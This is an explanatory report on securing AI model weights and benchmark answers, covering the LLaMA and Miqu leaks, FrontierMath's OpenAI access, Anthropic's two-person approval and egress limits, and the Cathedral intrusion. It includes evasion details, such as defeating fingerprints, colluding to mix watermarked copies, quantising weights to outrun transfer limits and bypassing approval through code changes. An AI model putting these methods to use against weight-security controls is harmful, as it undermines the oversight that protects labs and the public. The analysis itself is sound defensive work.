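Deterrence also depends on how likely and how severe the punishment seems. Google discovered the main theft about 19 months after the first upload, through an outsider's tip. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, called Google's handling of the insider threat "horrific". Sentences are also hard to predict. The U.S. Department of Justice announced a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, an engineer who had transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer. His sentence was almost four times as long as Ding's, even though he pleaded guilty. Gong's files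 concerned missile detection and other military technology, which probably explains much of the difference.

A similar case at xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, unfolded more quickly. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop in July, shortly before resigning to join OpenAI. xAI said it discovered the copying the following month when it reviewed its security logs. Within a week of the suit, a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. If xAI's allegations are right, it used its logs to identify Li within weeks, which helped it limit how a competitor might benefit, but he had already taken the files.

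Narrower access and live review are therefore more likely to prevent loss, though live review works only if someone follows up on what it finds. Google noticed the 66 files and questioned Ding within six days of the upload, which is respectable for a company of its size. It then accepted his assurances when it could have checked them against its own logs. The remedy is to search everything an employee's account has sent out, as far back as the logs go, before closing any alert about that employee. This takes little effort, even for a small team.

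## LLaMA, Mistral and FrontierMath: weights and test questions given to outsiders

Google allowed Ding to read its designs but not to take them home. Some developers deliberately give files to researchers studying a model, customers trying it early, or a sponsor who paid for a test. Once the file is on the recipient's computer, the developer can no longer control or log access to it. After two leaks of model weights, in 2023 and early 2024, the developers had little more than a list of the people who had received copies.

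### Meta's download links

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It published the code but sent the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. A week later, someone posted a link to a copy on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The copy was a torrent, so everyone who downloaded the files also passed pieces of them to others, and Meta had no central server to shut down.

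The leaker had mistakenly included in the torrent the download link that Meta had sent them. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who publishes as shawwn (2023), found the link in his half-finished download, and it still worked. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, but he could use the link to download the weights directly from Meta at 220 megabytes a second. The four models have 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, they total about 236 gigabytes, which would take about 18 minutes to download at that speed. Presser publicized the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes putting a copy of the weights on a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads.

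Like an API key, the link let anyone who had it download the weights as if they were the approved researcher. It was also the best clue to the leaker's identity. Presser assumed that Meta had generated a separate link for each person and could find the leaker by checking the link in the torrent against its list. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* also reports that the leak carried an identifier. A match would show who had received the link from Meta, but the leaker could have been a colleague or a thief with access to that person's email. Meta does not appear to have named anyone publicly. A more careful leaker would have deleted the link, and nothing reported suggests that Meta had marked the weights themselves.

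Meta's spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had tried to get around the approval process but that the company still thought its release strategy struck the right balance. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a takedown notice, which GitHub applied to a network of 403 linked repositories. The takedown made the files harder to find but did not remove copies that people already had. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought the result was worse than either full openness or full secrecy, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) add in *Position Paper* that governments also lose track of who is using a model once people can download it.

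In a June letter to Meta's chief executive, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley argued that Meta should have expected the leak (Hawley, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on Meta's own systems. Hosting the model would have let Meta keep control of the weights, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but it would have been much less useful to researchers who need to alter a model or look inside it.

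Meta chose to stop restricting access. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) reported on 18 July that the next version, Llama 2, was freely available, subject to an acceptable use policy. *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2023) describes Meta as giving up on recovering the first model and embracing its spread. Meta (2023) instead cited demand from researchers, who had sent more than 100,000 requests for the first version. Both explanations may be true. One bad approval is enough to defeat vetting, and vetting 100,000 requests at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of one person's work.

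### Mistral's watermarked copy

In January 2024 an unknown model called "Miqu" appeared on 4chan and quickly drew attention for its strong test results. Users suspected that it came from the French AI company Mistral, whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed it. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* quotes him blaming an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that it stored each weight with fewer digits to save space, and Mensch said it was also watermarked.

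Mensch did not name the employee or the customer, or explain what the watermark contained. The watermark may have identified the customer, or only shown that the model was Mistral's. He also played down the loss, saying that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly" and had since built better ones. VentureBeat reports that he did not demand the copy's removal but suggested that the person who posted it might credit Mistral. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, Mistral had built the model on Llama 2, which Meta was by then giving away.

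Neither company got its weights back. Meta apparently had enough information to trace one recipient, and Mistral at least knew what kind of recipient was responsible. Knowing this helps a company decide whom to trust next time, but it would have done little to limit the harm if the models had been dangerous.

### A different copy for each recipient

A lab can make each recipient's copy slightly different, so that a leaked copy can be traced to one recipient even if the leaker removes every name and link. For example, a private test could include eight marked questions, each with two harmless variants. One question might be about a baker called Anna or Maria, with the same numbers and answer. This allows 2⁸ = 256 distinguishable copies. The lab gives each recipient a different combination and records who got which.

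All eight questions identify one copy, but a leaker may post only a few. Each leaked question halves the number of copies that match, so three questions leave 256 / 2³ = 32 copies. If the lab has only ten recipients, it can choose combinations that differ in many places, so a few questions may be enough to identify the copy.

Two recipients can do more damage by comparing their copies and publishing a mixture. On average, two random combinations differ on four of the eight questions. The pair can choose either variant of each of those four, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible versions, 14 of which match neither of their own copies. If the lab has handed out all 256 combinations, each of those 14 matches an innocent person's copy.

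The remedy is to use many more marks than are needed to tell the recipients apart. Suppose ten recipients each get 100 marked questions with randomly chosen variants. Two of them compare copies, find about 50 differences, and pick one of their two variants at random for each. The resulting copy matches each culprit's on about 75 questions and an innocent recipient's on about 50, give or take five, so both culprits stand out. With five accomplices, the match with each culprit drops to about 60, which an innocent recipient could reach by luck.

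A leaker working alone can also have a chatbot reword every question, which would change the baker's name. Marks in the numbers are harder to remove this way, but different numbers can make a question easier or harder, so the recipients are no longer taking quite the same test. Marks also can't rule out a leak by the lab's own staff, since whoever prepared a recipient's copy could have leaked it too.

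Weights can carry marks as well. One method is to train each copy to give a particular odd answer to a secret question, then put that question to a suspect model. Later training might erase the habit. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 such question-and-answer pairs into a Llama model with 8 billion weights and found that they persisted after ordinary further training. That many pairs leaves room for the heavy duplication that catches accomplices. But the result assumes that nobody is trying to remove the marks. Later in 2025, in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and other colleagues attacked ten recently proposed schemes and got past all of them while keeping the models useful. So a mark may well catch a careless employee like the one Mensch described, but a lab shouldn't count on it against a capable thief.

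### What leaked questions do to a score

The more of a leaked test a model has memorised, the more its score rises. If a model can solve a share *p* of the questions without having seen the answers, and has memorised the answers to a share *f*, its expected score is *f* + (1 − *f*)*p*. A model with a true score of 30% that has memorised a fifth of the answers has an expected score of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%. A weaker model with a true score of 10% that has memorised the same share has an expected score of 28%, nearly three times its true score.

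A developer can inflate a model's score without training on any of the test questions, by running the test often and keeping the version that scores best. If ten equally good versions would each average 30% on a test of 100 questions, chance gives their scores a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, and the best of the ten will typically score around 37%. To do this, the developer needs either the answers or someone who will mark its attempts as often as it likes. Testers therefore try to keep the answers even from developers they trust not to cheat.

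Developers also let test questions in by accident, because they collect training text from the internet in bulk. To help prevent this, a test's creator can put a long random string, called a canary string, in every file and ask developers to discard any document that contains it. This fails if developers don't cooperate, or if someone copies a question without the string. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a public test with a canary string, had accidentally got into the training data. The string can also be used to detect leaks. If a model can complete it, the training data almost certainly contained it, though possibly from a web page about canary strings.

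GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, comes in an encrypted file with the password published next to it, which keeps out simple crawlers that collect text but not people. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many such tests, puts its detailed test logs behind a CAPTCHA to keep crawlers from collecting the questions in them.

Encryption can also hold answers back until a set date if the password is kept secret. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that First Proof, a challenge from 11 mathematicians, kept the solutions to its ten problems encrypted until 13 February 2026. For its third round, First Proof (2026) tested five systems between 2 and 5 October and published everything, including the human solutions, on 14 October. A small team can keep answers secret for a short time more easily than for years, but it must find new problems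 for each round.

Gated downloads work much like Meta's approval process for LLaMA. A user logs in, accepts conditions and may have to wait for the owner's approval before downloading the file. The owner has a list of users' names but no control over the copies they download.

Test questions are safest when they never leave the tester. A held-out set is a part of the test whose answers, and ideally questions, the developer doesn't get. If a model does much better on the rest of the test than on the held-out part, the developer may have trained on the part it had. But if the model runs on the developer's own servers, the tester must send the held-out questions there to run the test, and the developer could find them in its logs unless it has agreed not to keep any. The answers can stay with the tester, who does the marking.

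Outsiders also look for test answers, as they did in an intrusion in July 2026. The Mercor breach showed that a supplier's systems can be the weak point.

### FrontierMath and the sponsor with the answers

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems contributed by more than 60 mathematicians, in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, when most rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. On the same day Epoch released a new version of its paper, thanking OpenAI for support that Epoch had not mentioned publicly before.

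In January 2025 a post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that many of the people who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or put them in online tools such as Overleaf. Meanwhile, OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports.

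Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and all the solutions except those to a held-out set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

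Epoch's accounts of what it had told contributors are not quite consistent. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, wrote in reply to the post that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, without naming it. In its later clarification, Epoch said that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Epoch had disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who explicitly asked. In all three accounts, Epoch admits that it should have told everyone. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reports that Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, had heard from six contributors who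 did not know that OpenAI would have exclusive access.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. Several people urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help much, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had kept its word. Others pointed out that the promise did not seem to cover using the test to compare versions of a model during development. Neither company appears to have published a list of the OpenAI employees who could open the solutions, or said whether it logged who did. So if the solutions had leaked from OpenAI, Epoch could not have identified which employee was responsible.

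The held-out set was the better safeguard, but it wasn't ready. Besiroglu's reply implied that it already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI tested in December and the set of problems had also changed.

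Later results show that a small held-out set can prove little. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a stronger OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 others in the main set (Tiers 1–3). With sets of this size, chance alone produces differences of about 7.5 points either way, so Epoch could be fairly confident of contamination only if the gap exceeded about 15 points. On Tier 4, a later set of 48 harder problems, the model did worse on the problems OpenAI had seen, solving 25% of them and 55% of the rest. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

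### What Epoch AI has changed

OpenAI knew all the problems in FrontierMath's main set and could have hired mathematicians to solve the 53 for which it lacked solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that, for 20 of the 48 problems in that tier, Epoch withheld the questions as well as the solutions.

In June 2025 Sevilla promised that Epoch would keep ownership of its future tests, offer AI companies equal access, and tell contributors about sponsors before they started work. Epoch has since acted on the first two promises, at least for a newer test of unsolved mathematical problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that Epoch alone owns this test and that anyone can buy the programs that check answers. In July 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer, so it may still have an advantage, though its rivals can now remove it by buying the programs too. Epoch AI's *Funders* publicly lists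 OpenAI's purchase, along with its other paid work with Epoch.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the problems. The same page describes a correction in June 2026, when Epoch fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. Secrecy probably allowed some of these errors to last longer, because few people were allowed to read the questions. A tester can reduce this risk by paying independent experts to check the questions under the same confidentiality rules as the question writers.

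The secret also lost most of its value quickly, because a test that a model has almost completely solved can't distinguish it from a better one. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4. Memorised solutions alone can't explain that unless OpenAI has received more since, because it originally had solutions to only 28 of the 48 problems, or 58%.

Another approach is to use questions that have no secret answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026, and a computer program, the proof checker Lean, judges each attempted proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other systems scored zero. There is no answer key to leak, though later models may learn a solution once someone publishes it. This approach works in mathematics because a machine can check a proof, but it wouldn't work for most questions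 about how to grow a virus.

### Test material that is dangerous to read

A biology question precise enough to test whether a model could assist with a dangerous experiment may itself contain part of the method. One solution is to ask about something slightly safer. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (2024), which anyone can download, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. It is designed to cover knowledge that is related to dangerous work but not dangerous in itself, and it excludes questions considered too sensitive, so it measures the danger only indirectly. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), from the biosecurity group SecureBio and its partners, tests this more directly, with 322 questions about practical problems in a virology laboratory. SecureBio and its partners did not release the full set to the public, but several AI developers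 have reported scores on it.

Specialist groups, AI labs and government institutes therefore all hold some of this material, and the rules for reading it depend on the subject. US law restricts much information about nuclear weapons design to people with a security clearance, so a lab needs the government's help to test a model for it properly. Most information about dangerous biology is not classified, so access to unpublished questions about it depends mainly on contracts and the question holder's own rules.

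Under US export rules, showing a foreign national certain unpublished technical information, including some about producing dangerous pathogens, can count as an export even if both people are in the same US office. The lab may need a licence first, unless the person is a permanent resident. A lab with international staff may therefore have to know exactly who opened a file, which it can't learn from a shared login.

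Few people need to read the questions. A program can send them to the model and collect the answers, so the engineer who runs the test needs only the scores. Each expert who marks the answers can see only some of the questions. If six experts share 300 questions and two mark each one, every expert reads 100. The developer has more reason to see the questions, because it can't easily repair a safeguard without knowing which requests got past it. The testers can meet much of that need, and keep the test usable, by giving the developer scores for each topic and a few examples written for the purpose.

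A model's answers may be more dangerous than the test questions. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to attack software with recently discovered flaws, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI said it was reporting both to the software's maintainers. Until they fix the flaws and users install the fixes, the test logs may contain working attacks on real systems. An engineer allowed to read those logs but not the questions could still take the most harmful part of the test.

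## Anthropic: a second person must approve access to the weights

A lab that never shares its weights with outsiders still has to give some employees access to them. Engineers move the files between data centres, repair servers that fail to load them and change the programs that run them. If these engineers have standing access, meaning permission at all times, any of them can copy the weights, and so can anyone who takes over one of their accounts.

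Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023) proposed that nobody have persistent access to critical systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a coworker for it, for a limited time, and give a business reason. Anthropic called this two-party control and compared it to a vault that opens only with two people's keys. (NIST and a draft standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, use the term dual authorization.) Anthropic wanted the rule to cover every system involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying an advanced model. It said that it was already introducing the rule itself and that even new labs without a large company's resources could do the same.

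### One request from start to finish

By May 2025 Anthropic had automated the rule for access to its weights, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). To see how such a system works, suppose new servers crash whenever they load a model, and an engineer needs to open the weights file to find out why. The times below are invented.

1. At 14:00 the engineer logs in under a personal account and confirms it with a physical security key.
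2. The engineer requests access to that one file for two hours and gives the crash as the reason.
3. A second authorised person reads the request and approves it at 14:06.
4. The system opens the file to the engineer's account, and to no other.
5. While the engineer works, the system logs each read and copy under the engineer's name, next to the approver's name and the stated reason.
6. At 16:06 the permission expires, whether or not anyone remembers to withdraw it.

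Anthropic has confirmed that access to the weights requires a security key, a stated reason and approval at the time of the request, and that this access expires automatically. It also says that it logs security events centrally and monitors access to the weights, but it hasn't published what it records during a session.

Much of the benefit comes from access expiring. If 20 engineers have standing access, a thief who steals any of their accounts can open the file at any time, so the weekly exposure is 20 × 168 = 3,360 account-hours. If each engineer instead has access only for the two hours a week they need it, the exposure falls to 40 account-hours, about 1.2% of the original. Short windows also make the log easier to read, because any attempt outside an approved window is suspicious.

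### What the approver can and cannot check

A careful approver can check that the crash happened, that this engineer is responsible for fixing it, and that two hours of access to one file is reasonable for the job. The approver can also message or call the engineer to check whether somebody else is using the account.

The approver can't know the engineer's intentions or what will happen once the file is open. A program that diagnoses the crash and a program that copies the file both start by reading it. A lab could require the second person to read every command before it runs, but that would occupy two people for the whole session, and the approver would have to understand the work well enough to spot a disguised attempt to copy the file.

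Approvers also get used to saying yes. If one request in 10,000 is dishonest and an approver handles ten a week, they will meet a dishonest one about every 19 years. The lab can keep approvers alert by occasionally sending them a fake request that they should refuse. It can also cut the number of requests. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers tools that would let them work without direct access to the weights, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026).

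Collusion defeats the rule if the requester can choose the approver. The accomplice may not know what they are helping with. Linwei Ding's former intern said this about scanning Ding's badge. Assigning approvers at random makes collusion harder. If one of 19 possible approvers is an accomplice, each request has about a 5% chance of going to that person. But a dishonest engineer with a believable reason doesn't need an accomplice, since an honest colleague will probably approve the request. The approval then mostly adds evidence, because the log records what the engineer claimed to be doing.

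Two-person approval is harder for an intruder to get past than for an insider. Suppose that any of the 20 engineers can approve another's request, and that an intruder has a 1% chance of taking over any given account in a year. With standing access, the intruder needs only one account, and the chance of taking over at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With two-person approval, the intruder needs two accounts, and the chance drops to about 1.7%. This tenfold reduction assumes that each account is taken over independently. If all 20 laptops run the same management software, an intruder may be able to use a single flaw in it to take over both the requester's and the approver's accounts.

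Some engineers could also get around the approval step. The programs that train and run a model routinely read its weights without approval, so an engineer who can change those programs unnoticed doesn't need to request access. Nor does an engineer who can change the approval system. Anthropic therefore planned to combine approvals with mandatory review of production code. By May 2025 it required extra reviews for some changes to security software, and digital signatures to show who had made the changes. It also acknowledged that its controls had "exceptions and bypasses", which it was working to reduce, but did not say how many there were.

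### How Google uses the same rule

In its 2023 proposal, Anthropic credited the practice to "major tech companies" without naming any. Google is the most likely source. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, says that Jason Clinton, who was leading the team by early 2024, had long experience at Google.

Google's engineers described their version, multi-party authorization, in the book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020). They valued it partly as a defence against honest mistakes, since a colleague may notice that a command is about to shut down the wrong servers. Google also tries to keep people from working on live systems by hand. Changes go through automated tools or software that checks them first, with a closely audited emergency route for everything else. Google estimated that this could have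 prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it examined.

The book recommends approving narrow actions where possible, because a reviewer can judge an exact command but has to trust the person when approving two hours of access. Anthropic's published description, with its limited period of access, sounds closer to the broader kind of approval, though its internal tools may be narrower. The book also says Google addresses the shared weakness of centrally managed laptops by requiring further confirmation of sensitive operations from a separate, hardened device, such as a phone. An intruder who controls the laptops would have to compromise that device too, but the extra confirmation doesn't help against a dishonest employee, who has both devices.

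### Slowing the file down

One of Anthropic's May 2025 measures, which the company described as more unusual, limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The time a copy takes is the file's size divided by the connection's speed, so two terabytes (16 trillion bits) take about 27 minutes to leave at 10 gigabits a second and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits a second.

The limit helps even when an intruder has taken over an account, because it applies to all traffic leaving the protected area. An intruder with two stolen accounts and a properly approved request still has to wait 18.5 days for the copy to finish, and each day gives someone another chance to notice a steady stream of data going somewhere new. A lab can also set the limit based on how often it reviews outgoing traffic. With weekly reviews, a limit below about 26 megabits a second ensures that at least one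 review happens before the copy is complete.

These speeds are only illustrations. Anthropic hasn't published its limits. In May 2025 it called them preliminary and expected them to become low enough, over time, to make it very difficult to get the weights out undetected. Setting the limits had already been useful, because the company first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

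A thief can shorten the transfer by storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, much as someone had done with the leaked Mistral model. This cuts two terabytes to half a terabyte and 18.5 days to 4.6, but somewhat reduces the model's quality. If the protected area has ten network exits with separate limits, the thief can use them all, so the lab must also limit the total. Network limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

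A limit of ten megabits a second need not slow down service for ordinary customers, because it allows roughly 300,000 tokens of plain text per second, enough for several thousand people receiving answers at once. But a lab moving a new model to another data centre can't wait 18 days for the transfer to finish, so it has to lift the limit. That exception needs at least as much protection as the weights. Anthropic has said that it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

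The limit does little for smaller files such as Ding's, which would pass through a 10-megabit connection in about three hours at most.

### Which insiders Anthropic promised to stop

The approval rule and the data limit were among more than 100 security controls that Anthropic announced on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules, required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. Anthropic could not rule out that the new model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it applied the third of its AI Safety Levels, ASL-3, as a precaution.

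ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers' attempts to steal the weights. These attackers included criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. The requirement did not cover governments that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten other groups with comparable resources.

Eight days before the announcement, Anthropic narrowed the group of employees it promised to guard against. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It defined a sophisticated insider, regardless of skill, as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request time-limited access to them. Everyone else is a basic insider, and Anthropic promised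 robust controls only against the risk from basic insiders.

As a result, the promise excludes everyone who can use the approval procedure, and these employees have the best opportunity to take the weights. The engineer whose servers are crashing has to ask a colleague before opening the file, but Anthropic did not promise to stop that engineer from stealing it. With this definition, Anthropic acknowledges how little an approver can check.

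Critics disputed that the change was small. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees had such access, and if "systems that process model weights" included ordinary research tools, they could be a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a lab that can't protect against its own engineers may not be able to protect against hackers either. The critics also suspected from the timing that Anthropic had not met the old requirement and changed it to avoid breaking it. They had no direct evidence and accepted that the company might have complied throughout. They thought other AI companies had made weaker commitments.

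Anthropic called the change a "minor revision". According to the critics, it argued that weight theft was not a large part of the danger from amateurs making weapons. Its more general reason for leaving some attackers out was that the model would not make them much more dangerous. That is plausible for a government with its own weapons programme, but less convincing for an insider, who can sell or publish the weights and so pass them to the amateurs the safeguards were meant to stop. Anthropic did say it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

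### The policy in late 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since 8 July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic promises unilaterally to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It links to the May 2025 announcement for a description of them, so the minimum appears to include the approval rule and the data limit, although the company says specifics may change. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, including suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems.

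Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go much further on insiders. Anthropic says that once AI can automate most AI research, a developer should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could do little to cause a catastrophe. It says the controls should restrain the chief executive too. It also recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, the second-highest level. But it does not promise to meet these recommendations unless its competitors do.

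GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that some of these recommendations were Anthropic's own commitments under the old policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the new document a plan of action because Anthropic can change its contents at any time. The rewritten policy leaves Anthropic with a fairly clear minimum for access to weights, carried over from 2025, and a goal about insiders that it hasn't committed to meeting.

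Anthropic has since gone beyond the minimum. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next major model from November to January to improve safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had built highly restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

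### Cathedral Systems and the company's Slack

While Anthropic was strengthening the protection of its weights, a months-old start-up called Cathedral Systems got into its internal chat. The start-up, founded by former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, was taking part in a programme that pays outsiders who find security flaws. Its researchers attacked Anthropic's own software for several days without success. They then had AI agents attack the business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and the agents found a way in within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

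Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. A Reuters report carried by NDTV mentions channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Cathedral told Anthropic in early October and also alerted the software's makers. The Washington Post published the story on 26 October.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners and basic records of some user accounts. Anthropic said that Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or any weights, and that it had found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed the repairs.

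The two companies disagree about how Cathedral behaved and how much the break-in mattered. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) therefore called a frightening report Cathedral's best brochure. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post and thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have handled outside software much better.

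Anthropic also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access "the same day". The statement is unclear about whether that was the day of the first alert or the day of the report. Either way, the agents had already reached the salaries and transcripts.

The intrusion is only weak evidence that the controls on the weights work. Cathedral did not get the weights, but neither company has said whether it tried to or how close it came. The intrusion is stronger evidence about what those controls don't cover. Employees can't ask a colleague's permission every time they open a chat channel, and a data limit around the weights doesn't cover messages stored on another company's servers. Even if it did, it wouldn't help much, because messages are small and a few of them might explain a training method that took a year to develop. A hundred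 thousand messages of 500 characters each come to 50 megabytes, which a 10-megabit-per-second connection carries in 40 seconds.

A lab can apply the two-person rule to connections between programs. When an employee links a scheduling or sales tool to Slack, the tool typically receives a token that gives it standing access to certain channels, so it can read them at any time. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether Cathedral used such a token. A lab could require a second person to approve each new connection and the channels it covers, and make the permission expire after 90 days unless someone renews it. A lab with a few dozen connections would have a handful of these decisions to make each week. It could also move discussions of training methods to a separate system with no outside tools. Anthropic has a similar plan for research work, which it is moving into restricted environments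 to protect its algorithms.

### What outsiders can verify

Anyone can compare the versions of Anthropic's policy, which is how critics caught the May 2025 change. Anthropic also holds several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, for which independent auditors examined its general controls. These certifications give some assurance that the company manages accounts and keeps records properly, but they don't show whether approvers read the requests they approve or whether the controls would stop a thief inside the company. Anthropic says outside auditors reviewed the early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but it did not say what these were.

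Outsiders must take Anthropic's word for most of what they would want to know about the approval rule. The company does not appear to have published how many people can request access to the weights, how often they do, how many requests approvers refuse, or how long permissions last. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, devotes less than a page to the security of the weights in its appendix on monitoring internal use.

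Employees can check more, because the current policy requires Anthropic to show the complete risk reports to at least 200 of them. The policy also gives staff a way to report violations anonymously and rules out contracts that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Once a year an outside firm must check whether the company has followed its main procedures, though the firm doesn't have to judge whether they work. A full external review of a risk report is required only when the report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, but the trust that oversees Anthropic can also ask for one.

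Some secrecy is reasonable, because an attacker could use a list of approvers to choose targets and the exact data limit to work out how slowly to copy the weights. Yearly totals would reveal much less. If Anthropic published the number of people who can request access, the number of requests and the share refused, outsiders could see how many employees the 2025 exclusion covers. A refusal rate of zero over thousands of requests would suggest that the second person's approval is a formality.

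## OpenAI from 2023 to 2026: open internal research and tighter access

OpenAI's employees have disagreed since before ChatGPT launched in 2022 about how much of the company's research each of them should be able to read. Some warned managers and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain the technology relatively easily, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV that cited five people familiar with the matter. OpenAI has since restricted access to some of its most sensitive work. Its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, now also need access permissions.

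### The 2023 intrusion and Aschenbrenner's memo

Early in 2023, an outside hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from staff discussions. The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that executives told employees and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. The hacker took no customer data, and the executives believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

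Reuters reports that the stolen material included details of GPT-4. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. That rules out the systems holding the weights, but it also means any employee's account would have been enough to read the same discussions.

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, and he shared the memo with some board members after the intrusion. Nobody has publicly linked the intruder to China, so the memo is better read as a warning than as a report of Chinese infiltration. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. He has said the memo contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI denies.

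### Closed projects and a shared code repository

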